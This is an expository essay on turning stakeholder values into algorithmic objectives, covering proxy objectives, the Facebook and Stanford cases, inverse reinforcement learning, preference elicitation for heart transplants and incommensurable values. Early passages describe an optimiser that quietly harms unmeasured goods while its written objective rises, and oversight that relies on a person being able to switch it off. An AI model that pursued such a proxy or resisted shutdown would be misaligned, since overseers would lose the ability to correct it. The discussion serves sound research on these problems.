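Their example is a system that chooses what people see on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers' objective counts only revenue and quality. Suppose that the site starts with the figures in the first row below, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the algorithm raises revenue and quality together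 at the equal expense of the other two:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Written objective | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the algorithm does a lot of good, reaching the best possible overall value of 20. After that it does harm, but anyone who watched only the written objective would see steady improvement throughout. The last step adds 0.14 to the objective and takes 1.86 off the overall value.

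The floor at zero limits the damage in this example, much as a minimum wage limits what a firm can take from its workers. The result also depends on what people value. If owners and workers divide a fixed sum, and a dollar counts the same whoever gets it, an algorithm can keep moving money to the owners without lowering the total, so the theorem doesn't apply. It applies more naturally when each further gain to a group is worth less and each further loss matters more, as many people who want a balance believe.

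Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In one, the algorithm leaves everything outside its objective as it was, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. But the algorithm then has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the algorithm a new objective or switch it off. This is not enough alone, because the algorithm might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the algorithm reduces the omitted attributes only to use the resources elsewhere. The person then has to choose the attributes on which extra resources would do the most good at that moment. In the first row of the table these are revenue and quality, so the designers' original objective was right. In the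 second row all four attributes are equally worth improving, so the person should switch the algorithm off.

This requires someone who can see how all four attributes are doing, judge which matters most, and step in before the algorithm has moved far. The algorithm must not stop her from doing so. Seeing the attributes is probably the hardest part, since the designers could not measure well-being and so left it out. People can often recognise damage that they could not have put into a formula, so the remedy has some promise, but only if somebody is watching for that damage. The model also includes only one person, so the updates never depend on whether owners and workers agree about what has got worse.

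An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of an agent that earns a large reward for reaching its final goal but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective mistakenly gives even a twentieth of that reward for being at an intermediate step, the agent earns more on average by staying there and never reaching the goal.

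### Facebook's points for emoji reactions

Facebook treated reactions to posts as a sign that its users valued what they saw. In 2017 it began giving an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts in people's feeds, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post in October 2021. The reactions included love and anger, which counted equally. The formula recorded that someone had reacted, but not whether they were glad to have seen the post or whether it was true.

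Some Facebook staff warned early on that the weights might favour spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts that attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight on angry reactions to zero. Its researchers found that users then saw less misinformation and were as active on the site as before.

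A better number helped, apparently with little downside. But the company took about three years to adopt it, and staff had to study things the formula did not measure to find the problem. The new formula still did not account for truth, so a false post that people loved could do well.

### Trade-offs between measures and between values

In that case, Facebook did not have to choose between an active site and less misinformation. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, argues that people are too quick to assume they face such choices. When they find that two measured properties of a model conflict, such as its accuracy and its fairness, they conclude that the values behind those properties must conflict too.

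A written objective may use the wrong measure. A health system might look for patients with severe needs by predicting how much each will cost to treat. For Black patients, spending was a particularly unreliable guide to need, partly because of injustice. Making such a model fairer may appear to reduce its accuracy because accuracy is measured against spending. With a better measure of need, the model could become both fairer and better at finding the patients who need help.

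A model may also work alongside people. Fazelpour imagines two equally common types of patient. One algorithm has an error of 0.50 on both types. Another has an error of 0.45 on the first type and 0.65 on the second, which makes it worse on average. A doctor has errors of 0.75 and 0.45. If each case goes to either the doctor or the algorithm, depending on which has the lower error for that type, their combined average error is 0.475 with the first algorithm and 0.45 with the second. A hospital could therefore make more accurate decisions by using a model that is less accurate on its own.

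A policy meant to help a group can harm it over time. A bank might make its approval rates more equal by lending to people from a disadvantaged group who can't repay. The defaults would then damage their credit records and could leave the group further behind.

Fazelpour accepts that real conflicts between values remain. But the distinction matters for stakeholder formulas, because the choice of measure can create or exaggerate a conflict. If a firm measures its employees' welfare by pay alone, every improvement costs the owners money. More predictable working hours might help the employees at much lower cost, but the formula would not count that benefit.

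### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine had 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine for the first wave of its staff. *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (The Stanford Daily, 2020) reports that a formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, based on factors such as age, the prevalence of Covid-19 and state guidelines. The formula favoured staff who were over 65 or under 25 and those from the communities with the most infections. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, stress that people wrote these rules without machine learning.

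Only seven of Stanford's 1,300 residents (doctors in training, many treating Covid patients) made the list. In a letter quoted by KQED, the chief residents wrote that senior faculty who had worked from home since March were selected ahead of them. The formula gave too little weight to people's exposure at work. According to Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*, the residents heard that they lost out because they were young and had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation.

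The size of the first delivery mattered too. The head of paediatrics wrote that most residents and fellows would have been among the first 10,000 people, but that the leadership had not realised almost none would be among the first 5,000.

The chief residents' letter said the leadership had known of the error on Tuesday, three days before vaccinations began. On Friday, more than 200 residents and fellows protested. The hospital's chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, said the lists had been meant for review but people had taken them as final. Stanford apologised, abandoned the formula and asked departments to name the staff at highest risk. By the following Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine. A new method then sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure and still took age and health into account.

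Ross and Brodwin report that the original formula seems to have aimed at preventing deaths more than infections. That is a defensible value judgement, but the formula was probably a poor way to prevent deaths too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 68-year-old doctor at home has a 0.1% chance of infection and a 2% chance of dying if infected, so his risk of death is 2 in 100,000. A resident on a Covid ward with a 20% chance of infection and a 0.02% chance of dying if infected has a risk of 4 in 100,000. A score that adds points for age to points for exposure can easily rank the older doctor first, because it doesn't multiply the two chances.

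A better formula would therefore have prevented most of the damage, and the new method was also a set of rules. Stanford might even have corrected the original rules in time if it had first run them on its actual staff, as Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, recommended. But Sehgal pointed out that giving more weight to contact with Covid patients might undermine other aims, such as protecting staff who came from the hardest-hit communities. Testing could not determine how much weight each aim should get. One resident, Sharif Vakili, also objected that a hospital administrator was at no greater risk than a supermarket cashier. A ranking of Stanford's employees could not resolve that objection, because it did not include people who worked elsewhere.

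### Whether good judgement can become a rule

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) gives a reason to think that there will always be another failure like these, even though each one looks, with hindsight, as if one more rule could fix it.

McDowell starts with a kind person, who reliably sees what a situation requires. This takes more than sparing people's feelings, because sometimes somebody's rights matter more, and a kind person can tell when. If rules could capture this ability, anyone who had the rules and the facts could deduce the right action without using their own judgement. But McDowell thinks that people who try to write such a code will always meet cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong to them, even though they haven't changed their minds. He concludes that their moral outlook was never a set of rules.

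McDowell treats the claim about such cases as obvious to anyone without a prejudice, and he mostly argues against that prejudice, the idea that people can behave consistently only if they are following a rule that someone could write down. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a man is told to keep adding 2. The man does so correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004 and 1008, believing that he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both ways of continuing. McDowell thinks most people write 1002 because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgement can be consistent without a formula.

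This would be a problem for stakeholder weights, since McDowell denies that anyone can rank their concerns in advance for every situation. He also holds that some reasons silence others instead of outweighing them. A brave person who sees that she must stay does not treat the danger as even a small reason to leave. In a weighted sum, if a firm could save money by hiding a toxic leak, the saving would count as a benefit to the owners, although many people would say that it should count for nothing. A hard limit could exclude the saving, but only if someone had thought to write one.

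This line of argument has critics. *Virtues and rules* calls attacks on "algorithmic" ethics one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy. People can believe in moral rules without thinking that the rules settle every case. They can hold, as a rule, that breaking a promise always counts against an action, and use judgement to decide how much. This is a good defence of rules for people, but it does not help a programmer, who has to put a number on "how much".

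A more practical reply is that McDowell sets a very high standard. His virtuous person always gets it right, whereas an organisation only needs a formula that does better than its managers, who get tired and have favourites. McDowell agrees with Aristotle that the best generalisations hold for the most part. Such generalisations may be good enough for ranking thousands of similar patients, though perhaps not for deciding whether to close a factory. His argument doesn't show how common the exceptions are, so it gives no reason to reject a formula that works well in practice.

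His argument also leaves open whether people can teach judgement without writing it down. Pupils see a few examples, hear some explanation, and handle new cases correctly. But McDowell thinks they manage this because they share a common human nature and way of life with their teachers. An algorithm that learns from a manager's decisions does not share these in the same way, so it may match all her past choices and still judge new cases differently from her, like the man who wrote 1004.

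## Learning a decision-maker's values from past choices

Psychologists were turning experts' decisions into formulas long before machine learning became common. In the 1960s they asked clinicians and other professionals to judge many cases, recorded the information each expert had, and calculated which weights on that information best reproduced the judgements. Hammond and Adelman found the Denver council members' weights in much the same way. The approach is attractive for stakeholder decisions because a manager who can't state her weights still makes choices that may reveal them.

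### Models that beat the experts they copied

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) analysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on a personality questionnaire. He fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's judgements, then checked the psychologist and the formula against the patients' actual diagnoses. The formulas were generally more accurate than the psychologists they were modelled on, even when Goldberg built the formulas from a small set of cases and tested formulas and psychologists on new ones.

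The likely reason is consistency. A psychologist who is tired, or who has just seen an unusual patient, may rate a profile differently from the way she would rate it on another day, whereas the formula always gives the same profile the same rating. If her departures from the formula are pure noise, then

$$r(\text{expert},\text{truth}) = r(\text{expert},\text{formula}) \times r(\text{formula},\text{truth}),$$

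where $r$ is the correlation between two sets of ratings (1 if they rise and fall exactly together, 0 if they are unrelated). For example, if the formula correlates 0.8 with the expert and 0.5 with the truth, the expert correlates only 0.4 with the truth.

Her departures from the formula may also contain some insight, which the formula loses along with the noise. Goldberg found signs of this in the psychologists' judgements, which tended to depart from a weighted sum in cases where the truth did too. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* later reanalysed judgements of this kind, which the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected, using models that took account of how widely each patient's scores were spread. These models fitted the clinicians' judgements better than the linear one, so some of what had looked like inconsistency was a pattern that a weighted sum could not express.

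Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear formulas with random weights also predicted better than real judges, provided that each factor counted in the right direction. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) gives an example from graduate admissions. An equally weighted total of applicants' test scores, earlier grades and college selectivity correlated 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgements. Equal weights also did better than weights fitted to half of the students and tested on the other half.

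The formulas did not need to capture the experts' exact priorities to succeed, because students with high test scores often have good grades too, so almost any sensible weights produce a similar ranking. Stakeholder decisions are different because the aims conflict. In Foster and Rawski's wage example, changing the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6 moved the wage from the lowest option to the highest.

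Moral judgements also can't be checked against anything like a diagnosis or a faculty rating. When a manager departs from the formula fitted to her past decisions, she may have made a mistake, or she may have seen a reason the formula leaves out, and no later outcome will show which. Replacing her with the formula will probably make an organisation's decisions more consistent, but Goldberg's result is no evidence that it will make them better.

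### From choice frequencies to weights

When the data are pairwise comparisons, the usual starting point is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Developers also use it to train language models on people's preferences. It assumes that each option has a value to the person choosing, and that she usually, but not always, picks the option with the higher value. If $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ are the two values, the probability that she picks A is

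$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{v(A)}}{e^{v(A)} + e^{v(B)}}.$$

Dividing this by the probability that she picks B gives the odds of A, which are $e^{v(A)-v(B)}$. Taking logarithms leaves only the difference between the values. If each value is a weighted sum of the option's features, then

$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = w_1(a_1-b_1) + w_2(a_2-b_2) + \dots,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the amounts of feature $i$ in A and B. Equal values give odds of one to one, and the larger the difference, the more predictable the choice.

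Suppose, with invented figures, that a manager answers 200 questions about pay plans. In half of them, plan A gives employees 2,000 dollars more than plan B and shareholders 2,000 dollars less, and she picks A 73 times out of 100. In the other half, A gives employees 1,000 dollars more and shareholders 3,000 dollars less, and she picks A 38 times. The log odds are $\ln(73/27) = 0.99$ and $\ln(38/62) = -0.49$. Measuring money in thousands of dollars gives two equations:

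$$2w_E - 2w_S = 0.99, \qquad w_E - 3w_S = -0.49.$$

The solution is a weight of about 0.99 for employees and 0.49 for shareholders, so she counts a dollar to employees about twice as much as a dollar to shareholders. We can also use the weights to predict her answers to new questions. If A moves 1,000 dollars from shareholders to employees, she should pick it about 62% of the time. Real data rarely fit exactly, so a computer usually searches for the weights that fit best.

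Only the ratio of the weights reflects this manager's priorities, since their overall size reflects how consistently she acts on them. A colleague with weights of 2 and 1 would have the same priorities but would pick A 88 times in the first set of questions and 27 times in the second.

A perfectly consistent manager reveals less. If she picked A every time in the first set and never in the second, the log odds would be infinite. Her answers would show only that a dollar to employees is worth between one and three dollars to shareholders, and narrowing that range would take more questions with different amounts.

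In the model, mistakes are random and most common when two options are close, but mistakes caused by habit are systematic. A manager who habitually chooses a wage close to last year's will seem to care about employees if that wage was high, and about shareholders if it was low. Asking her more questions of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong weights.

### Inferring aims from a series of decisions

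A survey question can state what each option would give to each group, but a manager's real decisions rarely come with such a list, and their effects may take years to appear. Inverse reinforcement learning deals with such decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward (a number for how good each result is), and an algorithm searches for behaviour that makes the total reward as large as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with known behaviour and searches for a reward under which that behaviour makes sense.

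Delayed returns make it harder to infer a decision-maker's values from her choices. Suppose a chief executive spends 100 million dollars on a plant that will bring in 120 million after three years. At an interest rate of 5% a year, that 120 million is worth 104 million today, so she may just want profit. At 10%, it is worth 90 million, and her decision implies that she values something else about the plant at 10 million or more. An observer who sees only the decision cannot tell which rate she had in mind.

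Kang (2026) proves that a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning is the same probabilistic model as "dynamic discrete choice", which econometricians have long used to study decisions over time. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had already shown in 2002 that choices alone do not determine the rewards in this model. The researcher also has to fix how much the decision-maker discounts the future, how random influences on her choices are distributed, and what one reference option is worth.

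### The same behaviour, different values

All of this assumes that the decision-maker is trying to get what she wants and mostly succeeding. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They split a person into a reward $R$, which represents what she wants, and a "planner" $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$.

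If a manager always chooses the wage of 8.19 in Foster and Rawski's example, several explanations fit all her choices equally well. She may want a balance between shareholders and employees and have calculated it correctly. She may care only about shareholders but wrongly believe that workers will leave if she pays less. She may have no view and pay 8.19 out of habit. It is even logically possible that she wants the worst balance available and always chooses the best by mistake.

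Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is consistent with any reward, because some planner (a way of turning rewards into choices) would produce that behaviour whatever the reward. Their result assumes that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Whatever an algorithm does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward consistent with everything she has done.

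Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when faced with such ambiguity, makes things worse here. "She wants whatever she does" takes hardly more words than a description of what she does. A realistic account needs a lot of detail about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the empty explanations are close to the simplest possible. They also prove that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation in which the person wants the opposite, and that this explanation is about as simple as the original. Their claim that the realistic explanation is more complicated than the empty ones rests on a plausible but informal argument.

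People often work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this objection and conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what someone values. That seems reasonable for everyday cases, where nobody thinks that a man who trips on the stairs wanted to fall. But in a contested judgement, the assumptions are part of the dispute. A shareholder may attribute a generous wage to poor management, while a union official attributes it to fairness.

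Which explanation is right matters mainly when the algorithm has to correct the manager's mistakes or use new information. In familiar conditions, all the explanations predict the same choices, so an algorithm that only has to repeat her decisions can use any of them. But if the firm learns that workers would stay at a wage of 7.07, a manager who wanted a balance will keep paying 8.19, while one who cared only about shareholders will cut the wage.

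### Assumptions and data that help

In cases like that, it could help to record what the manager expected as well as what she decided, which takes little effort. If she wrote down beforehand that workers would leave at a wage of 7.07, an analyst has reason to attribute the higher wage to that forecast rather than to generosity.

The Bradley-Terry model makes the normative assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out a manager whose choices always get her the opposite of what she wants, but it also means that any systematic error a manager makes will look like something she values.

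Watching several people can also help. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by the finance professors Boris Nikolov and Norman Schürhoff with Volkan Cevher, Paul Rolland and Luca Viano, gives conditions under which the choices of experts who pursue the same objective in different circumstances reveal that objective, apart from an added constant that affects no choice. There are thousands of firms to observe, in varied circumstances. But if one chief executive cares about her town and another does not, a method that assumes they share an objective will attribute the difference in their choices to their circumstances.

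Events that change only one motive are more informative. In *The Shared Cost of Pursuing Shareholder Value*, Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2021) used changes in media coverage of firms' annual meetings, which affects how good a donation makes shareholders look but not how much good it does. They found that shareholders supported costly actions, such as Covid-related donations and private sanctions on Russia, when these improved their image. Shareholders whom the public associates less with the firm, such as financial companies with large portfolios, opposed them. The spending reduced productivity and profits at the exposed firms by 1 to 3%. An algorithm given only the donations might have concluded that all the owners were generous.

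Another approach is to calculate what a manager with a known objective would have done and compare it with what managers did. In *AlphaManager*, Campello, Cong and Zhou (2023) trained a neural network on nearly 20,000 listed American firms from 1976 to 2023 to predict how a firm would develop after given decisions. A second algorithm then searched for the decisions that would best serve a chosen aim. When the aim was short-term growth in market value, its decisions beat the managers' real ones by 10.1% a quarter. The paper also describes an extension that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer managers' preferences.

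A gap of 10.1% might mean that managers care about other things, that they make mistakes, or that the network does. On firms and periods outside its training data, the network explained 64.7% of the differences between firms in asset growth, but only 3.2% of the differences in growth in market value. Inferring values from the gap requires knowing how much of it comes from errors in the simulated world.

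### Recovering the objectives of firms

Nikolov, Schürhoff and Wagner (2025), in *AI in Corporate Governance*, made the most direct attempt to learn a company's objective from its behaviour. They developed a "corporate recovery theorem" that establishes when a machine can do this, and applied inverse reinforcement learning to the investment and financing decisions of a large set of firms. According to the University of Lausanne's *Predicting the unpredictable* (2026), the data cover listed American companies over several decades and include chief executives' pay and ratings of each firm's environmental, social and governance record.

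The recovered weights show that executives care a great deal about profit, but their objectives do not exactly match those of shareholders. The algorithm inferred that executives treat meeting environmental standards as a cost, and good social and governance ratings as benefits. The negative weight on the environment may not reflect what executives actually prefer, because if the financial data omit some compliance costs, the algorithm will attribute those costs to the executives' preferences.

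Nikolov and colleagues' main finding is that managers invested as though the shadow cost of capital were lower than most standard economic models imply, so those models failed to explain the firms' decisions. The shadow cost is the full cost to a firm of putting one more dollar into an investment, including costs that appear in no account, such as having less room to borrow later. The pattern remained after they allowed for obstacles to raising money, intangible assets, psychological factors and the environmental, social and governance ratings. A machine trained on these managers' decisions learns to invest the same way. If capital really costs 10%, it will keep approving plants like the one that costs 100 million dollars and is worth 90 million.

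### A bias to remove or a value to respect

Nikolov and colleagues treat the low cost of capital as a bias and propose a way to "debias" managers' decisions. Whether they are right depends on why managers invest so much.

A decision-maker's past choices may have been mistakes. The economist David Thesmar and his co-authors cite evidence that overconfident managers overpay for acquisitions and that managers' forecasts are often systematically wrong. An executive who invests too much because she overestimates sales is failing by her own standards and would presumably welcome the correction.

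Nikolov gives a less innocent explanation. He told the University of Lausanne that executives want to build empires because their pay depends on the size of the assets they manage. This is an aim rather than a mistake, so more accurate forecasts would not change it. Neither Friedman nor Freeman would defend this aim, since it benefits the executive at the expense of the people she is supposed to serve. A firm that agrees with either of them has good reason to keep it out of an algorithm.

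An executive might also accept a low return to keep a plant open in a town that depends on it. An algorithm with data on profits but not on the town would interpret her choice as a misjudgement of the cost of capital. The ratings that Nikolov and colleagues included may capture some of her concern for the town, but a firm's overall social rating is weak evidence of whether a particular plant supports a particular town. If the concern is real, removing it replaces her balance of interests with one that favours shareholders.

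Finally, the standard of comparison may be wrong. HEC Paris' *AI in Corporate Governance* (September 2025), which summarises the work, describes investment decisions as understating the cost of capital "relative to theoretical benchmarks". But the rules managers say they follow often overstate it. In a conference call for the first quarter of 2014, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at about 9 or 9.5% and said that it invested in opportunities yielding over 15%. Taken at face value, such a rule leads a firm to invest too little. But the rule may only offset optimistic forecasts, in which case the firm's decisions could still appear to understate the cost of capital.

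Better data could separate some of these explanations. An executive who has misjudged the cost should invest less after seeing the right figure. If pay is the cause, executives whose pay does not depend on the firm's size should overinvest less. Executives who are concerned about jobs should accept lower returns from a plant with many workers than from one with few.

Even if the tests pointed clearly to concern for jobs, someone would still have to decide whether the firm should keep that concern. Friedman would call acting on it spending the owners' money, while Freeman would call it part of a manager's work. Using shareholder value as the measure of bias settles that question in Friedman's favour before anyone has looked at the data. The method is promising for a board that wants to know what its chief executive has been pursuing, which is one of the uses Nikolov suggests. But the board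 should see the recovered objective and decide what to keep before it trains an algorithm on the original or corrected decisions.

### Asking people about heart transplants

Surveys avoid some of these difficulties because they can state what each option would lead to, so a mistaken forecast can't be the reason for an answer. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the US system for allocating donated hearts, which still sorts patients into 68 strict priority classes.

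When the lung committee consulted the public, it asked which patient attributes should count for more. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions confuse means with ends, since few people can tell how a given priority for blood type will affect the whole system. They instead asked about results, with each question comparing two imaginary systems on the six objectives in the table below. In one example, option B had 692 fewer waiting-list deaths a year than option A and gained more years of life from each heart, but gave 55 fewer transplants to patients from poor communities. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

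An algorithm chose each question based on the earlier answers. It tracked every set of weights consistent with those answers, took one near the middle, and constructed two options that would tie under it. Either answer then ruled out a large share of the remaining sets. If the weights were still too uncertain after up to 30 such questions, the algorithm switched to a slower procedure that is mathematically guaranteed to give an accurate result if the person answers consistently. Participants needed between 17 and 74 questions, and about 40 on average.

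This works only because the algorithm assumes that people's preferences are a weighted sum of the objectives. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if preferences could take any form in which more of a good thing is never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best compromise between just two people could grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

The survey went to members of academic communities, and 26 people completed it. Another 22 gave up after about eight questions on average, and the researchers excluded them. Of the 26, 14 had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the north-east of the United States. The reported characteristics do not include whether any of them were patients, donors' relatives or surgeons. The weights therefore demonstrate the method but should not be used to judge what Americans want.

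Each person then answered ten more randomly chosen questions as a test. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80% excluding the cases that people had found too close to call. Most of the failures were near-ties. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when the researchers accepted any prediction that scored the chosen option no more than 0.1 below the other.

They also gave language models the answers of the 13 people who had explained some of their choices in words. The best language model predicted 79.2% of this group's test answers, and the weighted sum predicted 82.3%. The difference is about four answers out of 130, which is too small to show that people's values are linear. But it suggests that the explanations contained little the models could use that the weights hadn't already captured.

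To get a single objective, Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights, which is only one of many ways to pool people's views. They then took the real donors and patients of January to March 2019 and calculated, with hindsight, which allocation would have scored highest. A neural network learned to imitate those choices without knowing the future. They tested the resulting policy in a simulation of the following nine months:

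| Objective | Average weight | Current rules | Life-years only | Learned policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
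| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Overall score | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

The learned policy achieved 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for the current rules, and did better on everything except distance.

These percentages depend on where each objective's scale starts. The scale for life-years starts at 5. If it started at 0, with each extra year still worth the same, the current rules would reach 73% instead of 66%, although no patient would be any better off. The order of the policies would not change.

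Most of the improvement also depends little on the details of what people said, because about nine-tenths of the gain over the current rules comes from life-years. A policy that considers only life-years, and so needs no survey, reaches 92%. The other weights account for the last three points, including a rise in the transplant rate for patients from poor communities from 60.8% to 66.2%. The simulation also relies on statistical estimates of how long each patient would live with and without a new heart. A policy that favours patients with high estimates will tend to pick some whose estimates are too high, so its real advantage may be smaller.

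Asking only about results also has a drawback. Some people believe that the sickest patient should come first, or that those who have waited longest have a claim, even if another rule would save more years of life. They could not express this by comparing totals. Such comparisons would also leave out Scharding's view that it matters how a decision is made, and not only who dies.

The learned policy would also be harder to challenge than the lung score, whose points are published. A heart patient's place would depend on her predicted life-years plus a correction from a neural network, and she could not trace that correction to anything the 26 participants said.

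## Values that do not fit on one scale

In the heart survey, participants could say that two systems were "too close to call". On a single scale, this answer can only mean that the two have nearly the same value. But a person may also give this answer because each option is much better in one way and much worse in another, and she cannot compare the two differences. Philosophers have long disputed whether such options can be ranked at all, and the dispute affects what an algorithm can learn by asking people.

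### Options that resist ranking

Chang (2013) explains in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that incommensurable items "lack a common measure", but that philosophers have meant several things by this. On Joseph Raz's strict definition, two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls options incomparable only if no positive comparison of any kind holds between them.

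The main argument that incommensurable options exist is the small-improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates with Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. A firm might face a similar choice between a childcare centre for its workers and cleaning up a river for its neighbours. The argument then runs as follows:

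1. The childcare centre is neither better nor worse than the clean-up.
2. The centre with an extra 1,000 dollars' worth of toys is better than the centre without them.
3. The centre with the toys is still not better than the clean-up.
4. So the centre and the clean-up are not equally good either, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.

No formula that gives each option one number can satisfy all three premises. If the centre and the clean-up get the same score, the option with the toys added scores higher. If they get different scores, the first premise is false.

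Some philosophers reject the first premise. They think one option is better, but people do not know which. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is. It may be indeterminate whether the centre is better than the clean-up, and a few toys need not change that, just as one hair need not settle whether a man is bald. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle his argument relies on.

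Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the argument but denies that the options are incomparable. She thinks they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, with each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor, so if one small step along the line cannot make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, Michelangelo must be comparable with him too.

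These views have different implications for a designer. If the manager is ignorant, more information should help her. If "better" is vague, several sets of weights may describe her equally well. If the options are on a par, Chang thinks the manager can commit to one and so create a reason to stick with it. No survey could discover that reason beforehand, because it does not exist until she commits.

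A designer can distinguish these cases from a near-tie by repeating the question with a small improvement to one option. If adding the toys makes her clearly prefer the centre, the two options were nearly equal. If she is still undecided after even 50,000 dollars' worth of improvements, a single number for each option probably misdescribes her view.

Treating such options as ties can also lead to a worse result over several choices. Suppose the firm gives up the clean-up for a childcare centre, and later gives up the centre for a slightly smaller clean-up. It never swapped an option for a worse one, but it ends up with less than it started with. Broome answers that someone who chose the centre over the full clean-up has also rejected any smaller clean-up, unless she changes her mind. An algorithm that handles each case separately keeps no record of what it has already rejected.

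### Trade-offs that people refuse to make

Sometimes people refuse to compare two options at all. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied sacred values, which a community treats as too important to trade for ordinary goods. They call a choice between a sacred value and money a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred values a tragic trade-off.

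In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, he could pay for a five-year-old's liver transplant or spend the million dollars on other needs, such as equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and two dying boys. Participants also read that he had decided either quickly or after long thought. Their average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was:

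| Choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| A boy's life or money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One boy's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People respected an administrator who thought for a long time about which boy to save, but resented long thought when the choice was between a boy and money. Even when he saved the boy over the money, outrage was 3.43 if he had hesitated, compared with 1.51 if he had not. An algorithm that puts weights on both lives and money compares the two in every case, so people may object to it even if it always saves the child.

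Recording a refusal to compare as an infinite weight would be a mistake, and Raz's account of friendship suggests why. He thinks that refusing to put a price on someone's company is part of being a companion, but he doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money. If it were, anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. An infinite weight would also commit the hospital to spending any sum on one child, and probably few of the people who refused the comparison would accept that.

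Refusals also depend on how someone presents the choice. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often give in when someone redescribes a taboo trade-off as a routine or tragic one. The new description is more accurate if the million dollars would buy equipment that saves other patients, because the choice is then between lives, but it is misleading if the money would go on salaries with little effect on patients. A designer should therefore say what the money would buy before treating either the refusal or the later answer as a person's considered view.

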